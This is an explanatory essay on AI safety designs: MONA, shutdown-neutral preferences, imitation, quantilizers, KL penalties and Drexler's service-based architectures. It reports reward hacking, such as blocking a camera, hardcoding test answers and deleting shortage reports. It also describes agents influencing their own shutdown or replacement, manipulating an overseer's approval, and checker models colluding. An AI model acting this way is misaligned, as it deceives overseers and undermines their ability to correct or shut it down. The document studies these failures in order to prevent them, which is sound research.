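A real overseer cannot calculate perfect approval, and may have to train a model to imitate good judgement. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a repackaged version of Google DeepMind's public code. Two small classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to cheating. The difference between the two estimates served as approval.

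| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the top two rows come from results Google DeepMind released with its code. Heath confirmed the contrast using those data, without repeating the full neural network training, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

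The system with learned approval never cheated, but in about 88% of attempts it did not do the task either. These were small pilots of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. A system that has barely learned to move boxes has little chance to cheat by blocking the camera. Longer training might produce a competent and honest system, or it might bring the cheating back. Which of these happens is crucial for MONA, because any large-scale use would depend on imperfect approval.

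### No preference for running longer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes removing an agent's incentive to stay in operation without changing its planning horizon. He suggests training the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until the agent is shut down. Between runs of different lengths, the agent should have no preference, which in practice means that it picks at random. Thornley proves that such an agent, if it also meets some other conditions, maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is.

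The hospital plans to replace its planner on 1 October. A planner with Thornley's preferences would try to run the pharmacy well until then and, in case the replacement fell through, until the end of the year. But it would not place even one worse order to raise its chance of staying past 1 October.

A test question from a later study shows the difference precisely. A model has to draft a speech for a mayor, and its score depends on when it is shut down. It can do nothing about the shutdown, or it can spend effort making an early one less likely, which lowers the quality of its work.

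| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence the shutdown | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will accept a lower score for each shutdown time to influence the shutdown, because this raises its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. An agent with Thornley's preferences compares the scores for each shutdown time separately, and does nothing because that scores higher in both cases.

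To train this behaviour, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays many rounds in a small grid, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. In round i, a coin earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value and m is the greatest total value the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, since collecting everything available earns 1 whatever the length. The number of possible lengths is k, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

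Suppose there are two run lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the short run in the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the first factor is 0.9² = 0.81 for another short run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a long one. The agent therefore does best by varying its choice and collecting as many coins as it can each time.

The 2024 experiments used very simple agents without neural networks. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained grid agents with the algorithms PPO and A2C for 100 million steps each, and two language models with 8 billion parameters on 2,048 written choices between short and long tasks. Neutrality measures how evenly a system chooses between lengths, and usefulness measures how well it does given the length it chose. Both have a maximum of 1. The table gives results on new grids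 and tasks, averaged over five runs for the trained systems. It compares the grid agents with agents trained on a conventional reward, and the trained language models with the original models.

| System | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
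| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The language models also answered 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, a type that their training had not included. Training cut Qwen's average probability of influencing the shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing the shutdown was the more likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. This is encouraging, because the models had learned only to choose at random between lengths, and random answers would have put the probability near 0.5.

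The result is still far from a demonstration with a capable agent. The models chose between labelled options in a description of a hypothetical shutdown, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly. The tests by Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, would be harder because they insert a stop request into the middle of long software tasks.

An agent that is neutral about how long it runs would also choose at random whether to end its own run, if it could guarantee either outcome without giving anything up. According to the 2026 study, however, real deployments are uncertain enough that no action guarantees a particular length, so a neutral agent should continue its work without trying to influence when it is shut down.

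Thornley's proposal leaves all five agent properties in place, so the agent can still have a lasting goal, plan far ahead and maximise over a broad range of actions. The proposal removes an instrumental goal that would otherwise follow from these properties, but it does not stop the agent from doing harm before anyone shuts it down.

### Tricks in one step and goals from elsewhere

Myopic training and approval do not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. Suppose the hospital sets up the shortage inbox itself and lets the ordering system manage it. Deleting a report would then raise the next day's score, so even myopic training would reward it. Similarly, the model in the test-writing experiment could have written a program that recognised the ten test inputs and printed the expected answers. Telling users what they want to hear is another example of one-step reward hacking.

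A designer can respond by making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. Keeping steps small enough becomes harder as systems improve, because a highly capable system might do serious damage with one message or one piece of code. Extending the horizon by a few steps can improve performance, but the effects are hard to predict. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 points and an agent with a two-step horizon loses 91.

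The theorem about incentives explicitly includes the overseer's approval among the variables that a MONA system has a reason to control. If the ordering system is allowed to explain its proposals, training rewards whatever explanations make the pharmacist rate them highly, whether or not they are true. But forbidding explanations would make complicated plans harder for her to judge. MONA removes only the incentive to manipulate her today to win easier approval next week.

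Training incentives are only one source of goals. A language model may already have picked up aims from human text, and may pursue them without further reward. A trained policy may also plan ahead internally even though training scored only single steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept that even perfect training with MONA does not rule out multi-step tricks, because a system may happen to take the first step of one if that step scores well by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than a system searching for such tricks. They also accept that the system will perform less well, since an overseer will not approve excellent plans that nobody understands. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

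## Imitation and limited optimisation

A system trained with MONA still looks for the action with the highest score, so it will find any one-step trick that the score rewards. A designer can instead limit the search. In the most extreme design, the system compares no scores and does what a trusted person would probably do. In less extreme designs, it chooses at random among the better things that person might do, or accepts any outcome within a set range.

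### Copying a trusted person

An imitator learns from records of what a person, the demonstrator, did in many situations. In a new situation, it estimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, then picks an action at random using those probabilities. If the head pharmacist orders 60 boxes on seven out of ten similar evenings and 40 on the rest, the imitator has about a 70% chance of ordering 60 and otherwise orders 40.

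Pure imitation removes maximisation and the need to choose actions by their expected outcomes, because the imitator only has to predict what the pharmacist would choose. If she plans three days ahead, her orders reflect those plans, and the imitator can copy the orders without repeating her reasoning. However, a close copy of a person may also copy her goals. The imitator is still permitted to take the same actions as before, but in practice it takes only those she might take.

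Errors can accumulate because each action affects the next situation. An imitator that orders too little on Monday may face a lower stock on Tuesday than the pharmacist ever did, leaving it no example to follow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite an earlier result that if an imitator errs in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator faces, the limit on its errors over T steps is T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% over 30 evenings, that limit is 0.9 errors, compared with 0.03 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

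Their own imitator asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted her actions. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. Suppose one of two leading models assigns a 70% probability to ordering 60 boxes and 30% to ordering 40, while the other assigns 50% to each. The imitator orders 60 boxes with probability 50%, orders 40 with probability 30%, and asks the pharmacist with the remaining 20% probability.

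Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's questions to the demonstrator become rare, and they bound the probability that the imitator causes any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The proof does not require a world that restarts after mistakes, which matters in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can be permanent. In a simulated example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent whose three clients would leave if her restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it consulted her an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but hard to check for a real person.

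Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor copy of a person, and training selects for good copies. The argument is persuasive about extinction, provided that no goal-seeking process arises inside the imitator. It is less reassuring about ordinary harm, because people commit fraud and make careless mistakes.

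Imitation also limits performance. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. The paper suggests that a predictor could go further by forecasting what a more capable, hypothetical person would do, but not beyond what any conceivable human could do. The hospital's imitator would be about as good as its pharmacist, and if she habitually ordered too much before holidays, it would too.

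### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the probabilities with which a person takes each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities. If γ(a) is the original probability of action a, the new probability is

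P(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, a quantilizer is a pure imitator. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

The design limits harm that the score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is zero or more, and let C be its average under the trusted distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

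expected hidden cost = sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (γ(a) / q) × c(a) = C / q

This holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

Suppose the hospital has records of 200 orders that pharmacists placed on similar evenings. It scores each by its expected saving and places one of the best 20 at random, so q is 0.1. One of the 200 orders emptied the supplier's warehouse and cost another hospital €1,000, which the score ignores. If the hospital repeated a random past order, the expected hidden cost would be €1,000 / 200 = €5. If the harmful order is among the best 20, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is €1,000 / 20 = €50, the full tenfold increase. If it is not, the hidden cost is zero. A maximiser choosing from the same records would place the harmful order every time if it ranked first. If it could choose any order, it might pick one that no pharmacist had ever placed, and the hospital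 could not use the records to put a limit on its cost.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit hidden cost in this way. A strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would exceed the limit if that action were the only harmful one. The best remaining strategy gives the highest-scoring actions as much extra probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

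The designer still has to choose q. The table shows the trade-off for the pharmacy, using illustrative savings and an average hidden cost of €5.

| q | Orders to sample from | Average saving by the score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 200 | €100 | €5 | €95 |
| 0.5 | Best 100 | €140 | €10 | €130 |
| 0.1 | Best 20 | €200 | €50 | €150 |
| 0.01 | Best 2 | €240 | €500 | −€260 |

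Of these values, 0.1 gives the best guarantee. If the average hidden cost were €20, the best value would be 0.5. The hospital may not know the average hidden cost, so it may not know how selective to be.

A quantilizer weakens maximisation and limits the system to actions the trusted person might take. It still chooses actions by their expected outcomes, and how far ahead it looks and whether it has a lasting goal depend on the score.

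### Three decisions in a row

The tenfold limit applies to a single decision. Suppose the supplier fills urgent orders from a regional reserve, and three urgent orders on consecutive evenings would empty it. The pharmacist places an urgent order on 2% of evenings, regardless of what she did the evening before, so the chance of three in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Urgent orders score well because they prevent shortages. If they all rank in the best tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 20% chance of placing one each evening. Its chance of placing three in a row is then 0.2³, or 0.8%, a thousand times higher than the pharmacist's.

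In general, n separate decisions can multiply the risk of a harmful combination by (1/q)ⁿ. If the harms from separate decisions simply add up, the total stays within 1/q times the original, but a designer who doesn't know what the harms are cannot be sure that they add up this way.

The hospital could restore the tenfold limit by sampling from the best tenth of complete three-evening plans, but this approach makes the quantilizer less useful as plans get longer. If scores on different evenings are independent and follow a bell curve, sampling from the best tenth of year-long plans raises the average score per evening by only about a nineteenth as much as sampling separately each evening would.

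*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a guarantee for long sequences of actions when the reward signal is false in some states. For example, if 100 states contribute equally to a policy's average reward of 0.9, and 10 of them are really worth nothing, the true average is at least 0.81. But the guarantee is often weak because a policy typically spends only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

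### Experiments with quantilizers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Human attempts | Score | Designer's aim | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
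| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Score points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked the human attempts by score and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the attempts and with a maximiser trained by reinforcement learning.

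The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three tasks. But only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, and the quantilizers for Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse, so a designer would usually have done about as well by copying all the demonstrations.

The results also did not follow the theory closely. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. This is probably because people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to do better, so the score was a useful guide within the range of human attempts. The networks also only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

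Carey found that quantilizing offers the best guarantee when an action may be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains do not, either maximising the score or imitating gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. For example, some past orders may have done great unrecorded good that balanced the unrecorded harm of others, and selecting orders by score could keep the harmful ones while dropping those that made up for them.

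### Best-of-N sampling and reference models

Some developers of language models use best-of-N sampling, which is closely related to quantilizing. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N samples, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its probability in a single sample. The limit on hidden harm is therefore the same as a quantilizer's, with N in place of 1/q.

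*From Curiosity to Caution* describes how performance usually rises and then falls as N increases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit errors in the scoring model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which performance fell once N exceeded 16. The labels recording which answers were better had 25% noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. The pharmacy table shows the same trade-off, but these experiments measure the general quality of answers and provide little evidence about rare, severe harm.

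Researchers have looked for ways to sample more answers without this decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses deliberately pessimistic estimates of the score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) separates the number of samples from the setting that controls how far the choice may depart from the original model. With that setting fixed, performance does not fall as the number of samples grows.

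A more common method is to train a model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

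Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and two answers are equally likely under the reference model, one that scores 10 points higher becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, however high its score.

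The course of training can matter as well as the model's final distance from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a procedure that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In theory, doing this k times should give the same result as dividing the penalty by k. In the experiments, the procedure reached a similar score to dividing the penalty but a significantly higher true reward.

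Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty is no longer a reliable way to control an advanced agent when the reference is a prediction of a trusted person instead of the person herself. A predictor that is uncertain about an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a harmful order a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could place that order 10% of the time and still respect its limit. The imitator that uses the lowest probability from several models is safer here, because it won't place the order if even one leading model rules it out.

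### Aiming for a range

Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficing pharmacy system might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of avoiding a recorded shortage. It does not have to look for the best plan, but it could choose one that falsifies the records. As MIRI notes, a satisficer might also build a maximiser, because a maximiser would easily meet the threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if the trusted person would almost never do so.

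Aspiration-based designs give the system a range to aim for, often with upper as well as lower limits. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a planner designed to keep the expected totals of several quantities within a user-specified aspiration set. In the paper's example, a user wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. The planner gains nothing by buying an eleventh piece or by finding the cheapest fruit in the city.

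The planner works out which expected totals it can achieve from each situation. At every step, it chooses an action at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the target range. After seeing the result, it works out a new target range for the remaining steps. If a hospital wants an expected total of 100 boxes over two evenings, the planner could toss a coin to order either 40 or 60 boxes on the first evening, then order the rest of the 100 on the second.

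Dima and colleagues prove that the planner meets any achievable aspiration, provided its model of the world is correct. The preparation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in that model. Many policies usually meet the aspiration, so the planner can favour cautious actions when choosing among them.

However, the guarantee applies only to averages. A planner that ordered nothing half the time and 200 boxes the other half would also have an expected total of 100, so the additional preference for caution is important. The aspiration set restricts only the quantities the user thought to include. If it leaves out the needs of other hospitals, the planner may take their supplies to meet its own target.

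The planner in this design no longer maximises its main goal, but it still chooses by expected outcomes, follows its goal until the task ends, can plan as far ahead as the task requires, and has the same range of actions. Unlike a quantilizer, the design doesn't need a trusted distribution, so it lacks the protection that such a distribution provides.

### How much choice is left

Some critics regard a quantilizer as an optimiser with a short output. Picking one option out of 2ⁿ takes n bits of information, so a quantilizer's choice takes about log₂(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. An optimiser limited to 20 bits could still pick the most effective of a million computer programs, and that program might be dangerous. On this view, anyone who would distrust an optimiser despite its short output should also distrust a quantilizer.

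The comparison works when the quantilizer samples from arbitrary programs, because that distribution was unsafe to begin with. The comparison is much less worrying when the quantilizer picks one of ten orders that a careful pharmacist might have placed. The number of bits also matters for safety, because n bits of choice can multiply the expected hidden harm by at most 2ⁿ. How useful this limit is depends on how harmful the original distribution was.

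The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing adds little to the model it samples from. A language model trained on human text is a natural source of human-like actions. To get 10 bits of selection, the system has to generate about 1,000 plans and keep the best, and a larger model might achieve more with the same compute. Greater selection also brings in stranger plans, possibly including some that imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable person. Quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful.

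One commenter replies that a quantilizer should be safer than a system trained to maximise a score, but not safer than the model it samples from. The commenter suggests training another model on the selected plans to avoid repeated sampling, but considers an unsafe original distribution the more serious problem. In Carey's results, quantilizers clearly did better than maximisers but seldom better than imitation, which fits both sides of this exchange.

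### Power-seeking without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises a different doubt, because its results cover satisficers, best-of-N choosers and some quantilizers as well as maximisers. People can redirect any of these systems by changing the values it gives to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, it survives half the time, so no order makes death more likely than survival.

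On average, the satisficer, a maximiser and a system that picks an outcome at random all survive two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a satisficer to be safer than a maximiser. However, like the earlier theorem about optimal policies, it is based on counting possible values and does not predict which ones training will produce.

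For quantilizers, the theorem assumes that the trusted distribution gives every option the same probability, which isn't true of a distribution based on a careful person. If the pharmacist has a one-in-a-million chance of interfering with her own replacement, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises that chance to at most one in 100,000 in a single decision, whatever the score rewards. The theorem does not apply to a pure imitator, because an imitator uses no values that anyone could rearrange.

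An aspiration-based planner can have a reason to resist replacement even though it doesn't maximise. Suppose its target is 340 to 350 days a year without a shortage, counting only the days when it is in charge. If the hospital replaces it on 1 October, the planner can reach at most 273 days, so it has to delay the replacement to meet the target. With a target of 250 to 365 days, it would not have that reason, because it could meet the target before October.

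## Dividing decisions among limited services

The planner with a yearly target has a reason to delay its replacement because a single system holds the target, works out how to meet it and carries out the plan. A hospital could instead divide this work among separate programs, where each has a narrow task and none has the yearly total as a goal.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the general case for dividing decisions among limited services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI could come to do almost any task better than people can without anyone building a single agent with lasting goals of its own.

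### Comprehensive AI services

A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a task of limited scope and duration. His main example is machine translation, which takes in text and returns text. Knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives improves a program's translations, but the program still has no goal beyond translating the current sentence.

Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services, "comprehensive" because it includes the service of developing new services. When no existing program can do a job, development services design, train and test one that can, so no program has to modify itself. Makers of self-driving cars already work this way, pooling data from many vehicles and retraining the software centrally instead of letting each car learn alone.

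Engineering design shows how services could handle a task that seems to need an agent. One service talks to the client and writes a rough description of what the client wants. Another turns the description into technical requirements. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and a library stores the results for reuse. Together they could design a spacecraft, though none of them has the goal of getting it built.

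Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation can make a service safer. If training penalises a service for computing time and side effects, abilities it doesn't need lower its score, so training tends to remove them. This works only for the kinds of resource use and side effects that the designers measure.

### Open agencies

Drexler later adapted the idea to language models and called the result an open agency. "Agency" here means an organisation, such as a construction firm, not the property of being an agent. Several models propose plans for a goal stated in a prompt, and the agency discards most of them. Other models criticise and compare the plans. Task-specific agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* is explicit that people choose between the plans, with advice from competing AI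 systems. It also adds systems that monitor the work and report to people.

Each request includes the goal, so people can change it by writing a new prompt, and a planning model has no goal of its own that would lead it to resist the change. Planning models also have to write down their plans for other systems to carry out, so people can read the plans and reject any that are poorly explained.

Drexler divides roles rather than abilities, so one very capable model could fill every role. He also accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task such as driving a car. Ordering a drug every evening is arguably such a task, whereas he has larger projects in mind, such as building a factory. The pharmacy is still a useful example because it is small enough to specify every part.

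### The pharmacy in five parts

| Service | Receives | Returns | Remembers | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Stock, admissions, delivery notices | Probabilities for demand until the next evening's order would arrive | Nothing between evenings | Contact anyone |
| Option generation | Stock, storage space, price list | Up to ten orders, each a supplier and a quantity | Nothing between evenings | Propose any other kind of action |
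| Risk checking | Stock, forecasts, proposed orders, the hospital's limits | "Pass" or "block" for each order, with a reason | Nothing between evenings | Change an order or add one |
| Choice | Orders that passed | One order | Nothing between evenings | Use a rule that staff have not approved |
| Purchasing | The chosen order | The supplier's confirmation | Each order until it arrives | Buy more than 100 boxes a day or edit stock records |

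Suppose 35 boxes are in stock on Thursday evening. The forecasting service gives a 4% chance that Friday's demand will exceed 35. The option generator proposes orders of 0, 20, 65 and 90 boxes. The risk checker blocks the order of 0 because the hospital accepts a risk of at most 2%, and the order of 90 because the storeroom holds only 100 boxes. The choice service follows its rule of taking the smallest order that passed, and the purchasing service buys 20 boxes.

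The system is autonomous because no pharmacist approves that order, though staff set the limits and the rule for choosing between orders in advance. If a pharmacist made that choice every evening, as a strict open agency would require, the system would be safer partly because it would no longer be autonomous.

### Keeping a service within its limits

The hospital can enforce limits on scope with ordinary code and permissions, which hold even if a model ignores its instructions. Only the purchasing service has the password for the supplier's website. The scaffold accepts a supplier code and a whole number from the option generator and discards anything else. Drexler adds that a service can't pass on information it never received, even if the parts communicate in a code nobody understands. Staff can also monitor which other services each one calls, so a pharmacy service that looked up the staff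 rota would stand out.

The scaffold can easily limit running time by stopping each service after a minute, but this does not limit the planning horizon, since a program can write a ten-year plan in a minute. A service's planning horizon depends on which consequences count in its training or rule, so the hospital must also score each service on its own task and not on the year's shortages.

To limit memory, the hospital keeps each model's weights fixed during use and clears its working memory after each task. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's forum post about the design, suggests short sessions of this kind, with a check that each input resembles the training data. Staff can test for hidden memory by running a service with the same input and random seed after different histories and comparing the outputs. But a service with no internal memory may still be able to store information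 in external records. For example, if the option generator could attach comments to its orders and read them the next evening, the order log would serve as its memory. The hospital therefore has to restrict every record that a service can both write and later read.

### Coherence within a task

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational system does not need such complete preferences. People weigh price against quality when they buy groceries, but they may have no settled ranking of two careers. Similarly, a tool needs consistent preferences only within its task.

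Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and others showing that a system with gaps can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it lacks such a rule, others could exploit the gaps, as they could exploit the purchasing program that paid to end up where it started.

The simplest way to build such a tool is to keep its scope local. A program that runs for a limited time on a given input, and has no representation of the world around it, cannot prefer to keep running. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put most AI systems of 2024 in this class, including self-driving cars. The description fits the forecasting service, but it fits current language model agents less well, since some behaved differently in the tests by Zhang and colleagues when they risked being deleted.

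For assistants that work across many tasks, an obvious design is a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state of the world s and the context c, such as the user's current instruction. If the assistant adds up its rewards over T steps, its total utility is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An assistant that earns more reward in one context than in another has a reason to influence which context it is in. Suppose it earns 0.9 points a day for routine ordering and 0.5 points a day for rationing in an emergency. Over ten days, it earns 9 points if staff never declare an emergency and 7 if they declare one after five days. It could gain 2 points by persuading staff that an epidemic is not serious.

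Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose preferences that are complete only among options with the same schedule of contexts. The assistant would rank the ways to handle ten routine days, and the ways to handle five routine days followed by five days of rationing, but would not compare one schedule with the other. It would then have no reason to prevent the emergency declaration. The idea generalises Thornley's proposal for shutdown, treating shutdown as a switch to a context with no further reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train such preferences at scale, but add that doing so may be unnecessary if all powerful systems stay local in scope.

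### Whether the whole is an agent

Drexler argues that a system of services need not maximise any utility function, even if each service does. Suppose three services assess suppliers A, B and C by price, speed and reliability, and the majority decides.

| Service | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Reliability | C | A | B |

Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Together, the services have circular preferences, although each one's preferences are consistent. This supports Drexler's claim but offers little reassurance about safety, because a group with circular preferences can still buy up a region's entire stock of a drug. His other argument is more useful to a designer, namely that a client can consult one service and ignore its rival, or keep the two from communicating, neither of which is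 possible with a single agent.

The pharmacy's five services together are a very limited agent by the causal test. If the supplier warns that deliveries will be slow, the services forecast more days ahead and order more, so together they choose by expected outcomes. But they carry no goal from one evening to the next, look ahead only until the next order would arrive, stop at the smallest acceptable order and can only buy boxes. Most of this comes from the limits themselves, and a single program with the same limits would have the same five properties. Dividing the work makes the limits easier to enforce, because no service has both the information and the permissions to exceed them, and staff can read what the services send each other.

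A system of services can also drift towards a result that none of them aims for. Suppose the hospital retrains the forecasting service each month on the number of boxes that leave the storeroom, and changes the choice rule to order 10% more than the forecast. If the wards take whatever is available and keep the surplus in cupboards, use appears to grow by 10% a month. After a year, it has risen from 15 boxes a day to 47. The system is acquiring resources, which is a classic instrumental goal, though no service has that goal.

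Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, like the growth of a plant towards light. He expects systems of services to show tropisms towards self-preservation and resources, since people keep useful software and pay for it. He thinks an economy has similar tendencies without having a will. If the hospital locks the ward cupboards, the growth in stock stops, whereas an agent that wanted more stock would look for another way to get it. But a tropism can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, as Knight Capital's order router did.

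The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a harder objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that some service has to combine the others for each new task, which takes a broad understanding of the world and perhaps long periods of planning and monitoring. If that service is goal-directed, it can use the others to reach its goals, however limited each one is. In the hospital, a manager program might select new versions of the five services each month to reduce reported shortages. It could learn to favour a supplier whose product code sends shortage reports to a file that nobody counts, even though each of the five services would still be doing its own task.

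Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the manager could itself consist of limited services, so the dispute turns to how well large tasks divide. Ngo doubts that they divide well. To write his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that work. Developers could let training find the divisions, but people might not understand what each part did. Ngo points out that if such parts counted as services, each lobe of the human brain would too, and calling the lobes services wouldn't make the brain safer.

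Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from early 2026, uses human institutions as an example of divided work. Separate teams plan, decide, build and monitor, and together they send spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands the whole project. The example shows that people can divide very large tasks, but it is weaker evidence that dividing them is safe. Boeing's engineers, its test pilots and the regulator had separate roles, and they still did not stop the 737 MAX from entering service with a flaw in MCAS, part of its flight-control software.

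The two are closer on the central point than they first appear. In his 2019 report, Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that combined services could develop risky agent-like behaviour, which he wants researchers to study. According to Ngo, Drexler also agrees that it would be dangerous to give a whole system of services an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. So a system of non-agents need not be an agent, but dividing the work does not guarantee that it won't become one.

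### Whether the parts could collude

The checks in an open agency fail if the systems that propose plans and the systems that criticise them collude against the people they serve. Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult. Collusion is harder among many systems with different training and opposed tasks than among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly. It is harder still if the systems have no memory of earlier rounds and a single objection can expose the collusion.

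Suppose each of ten checkers has a 30% chance of objecting to a harmful plan. If their judgements are independent, at least one objects 97% of the time. If all ten are copies of one model with the same information, the figure may be close to 30%. An open agency that uses one model in every role, as Drexler allows, would therefore lose much of this protection. But if each independent checker also wrongly objects to 2% of good plans, and any objection blocks a plan, the hospital loses 18% of its good plans.

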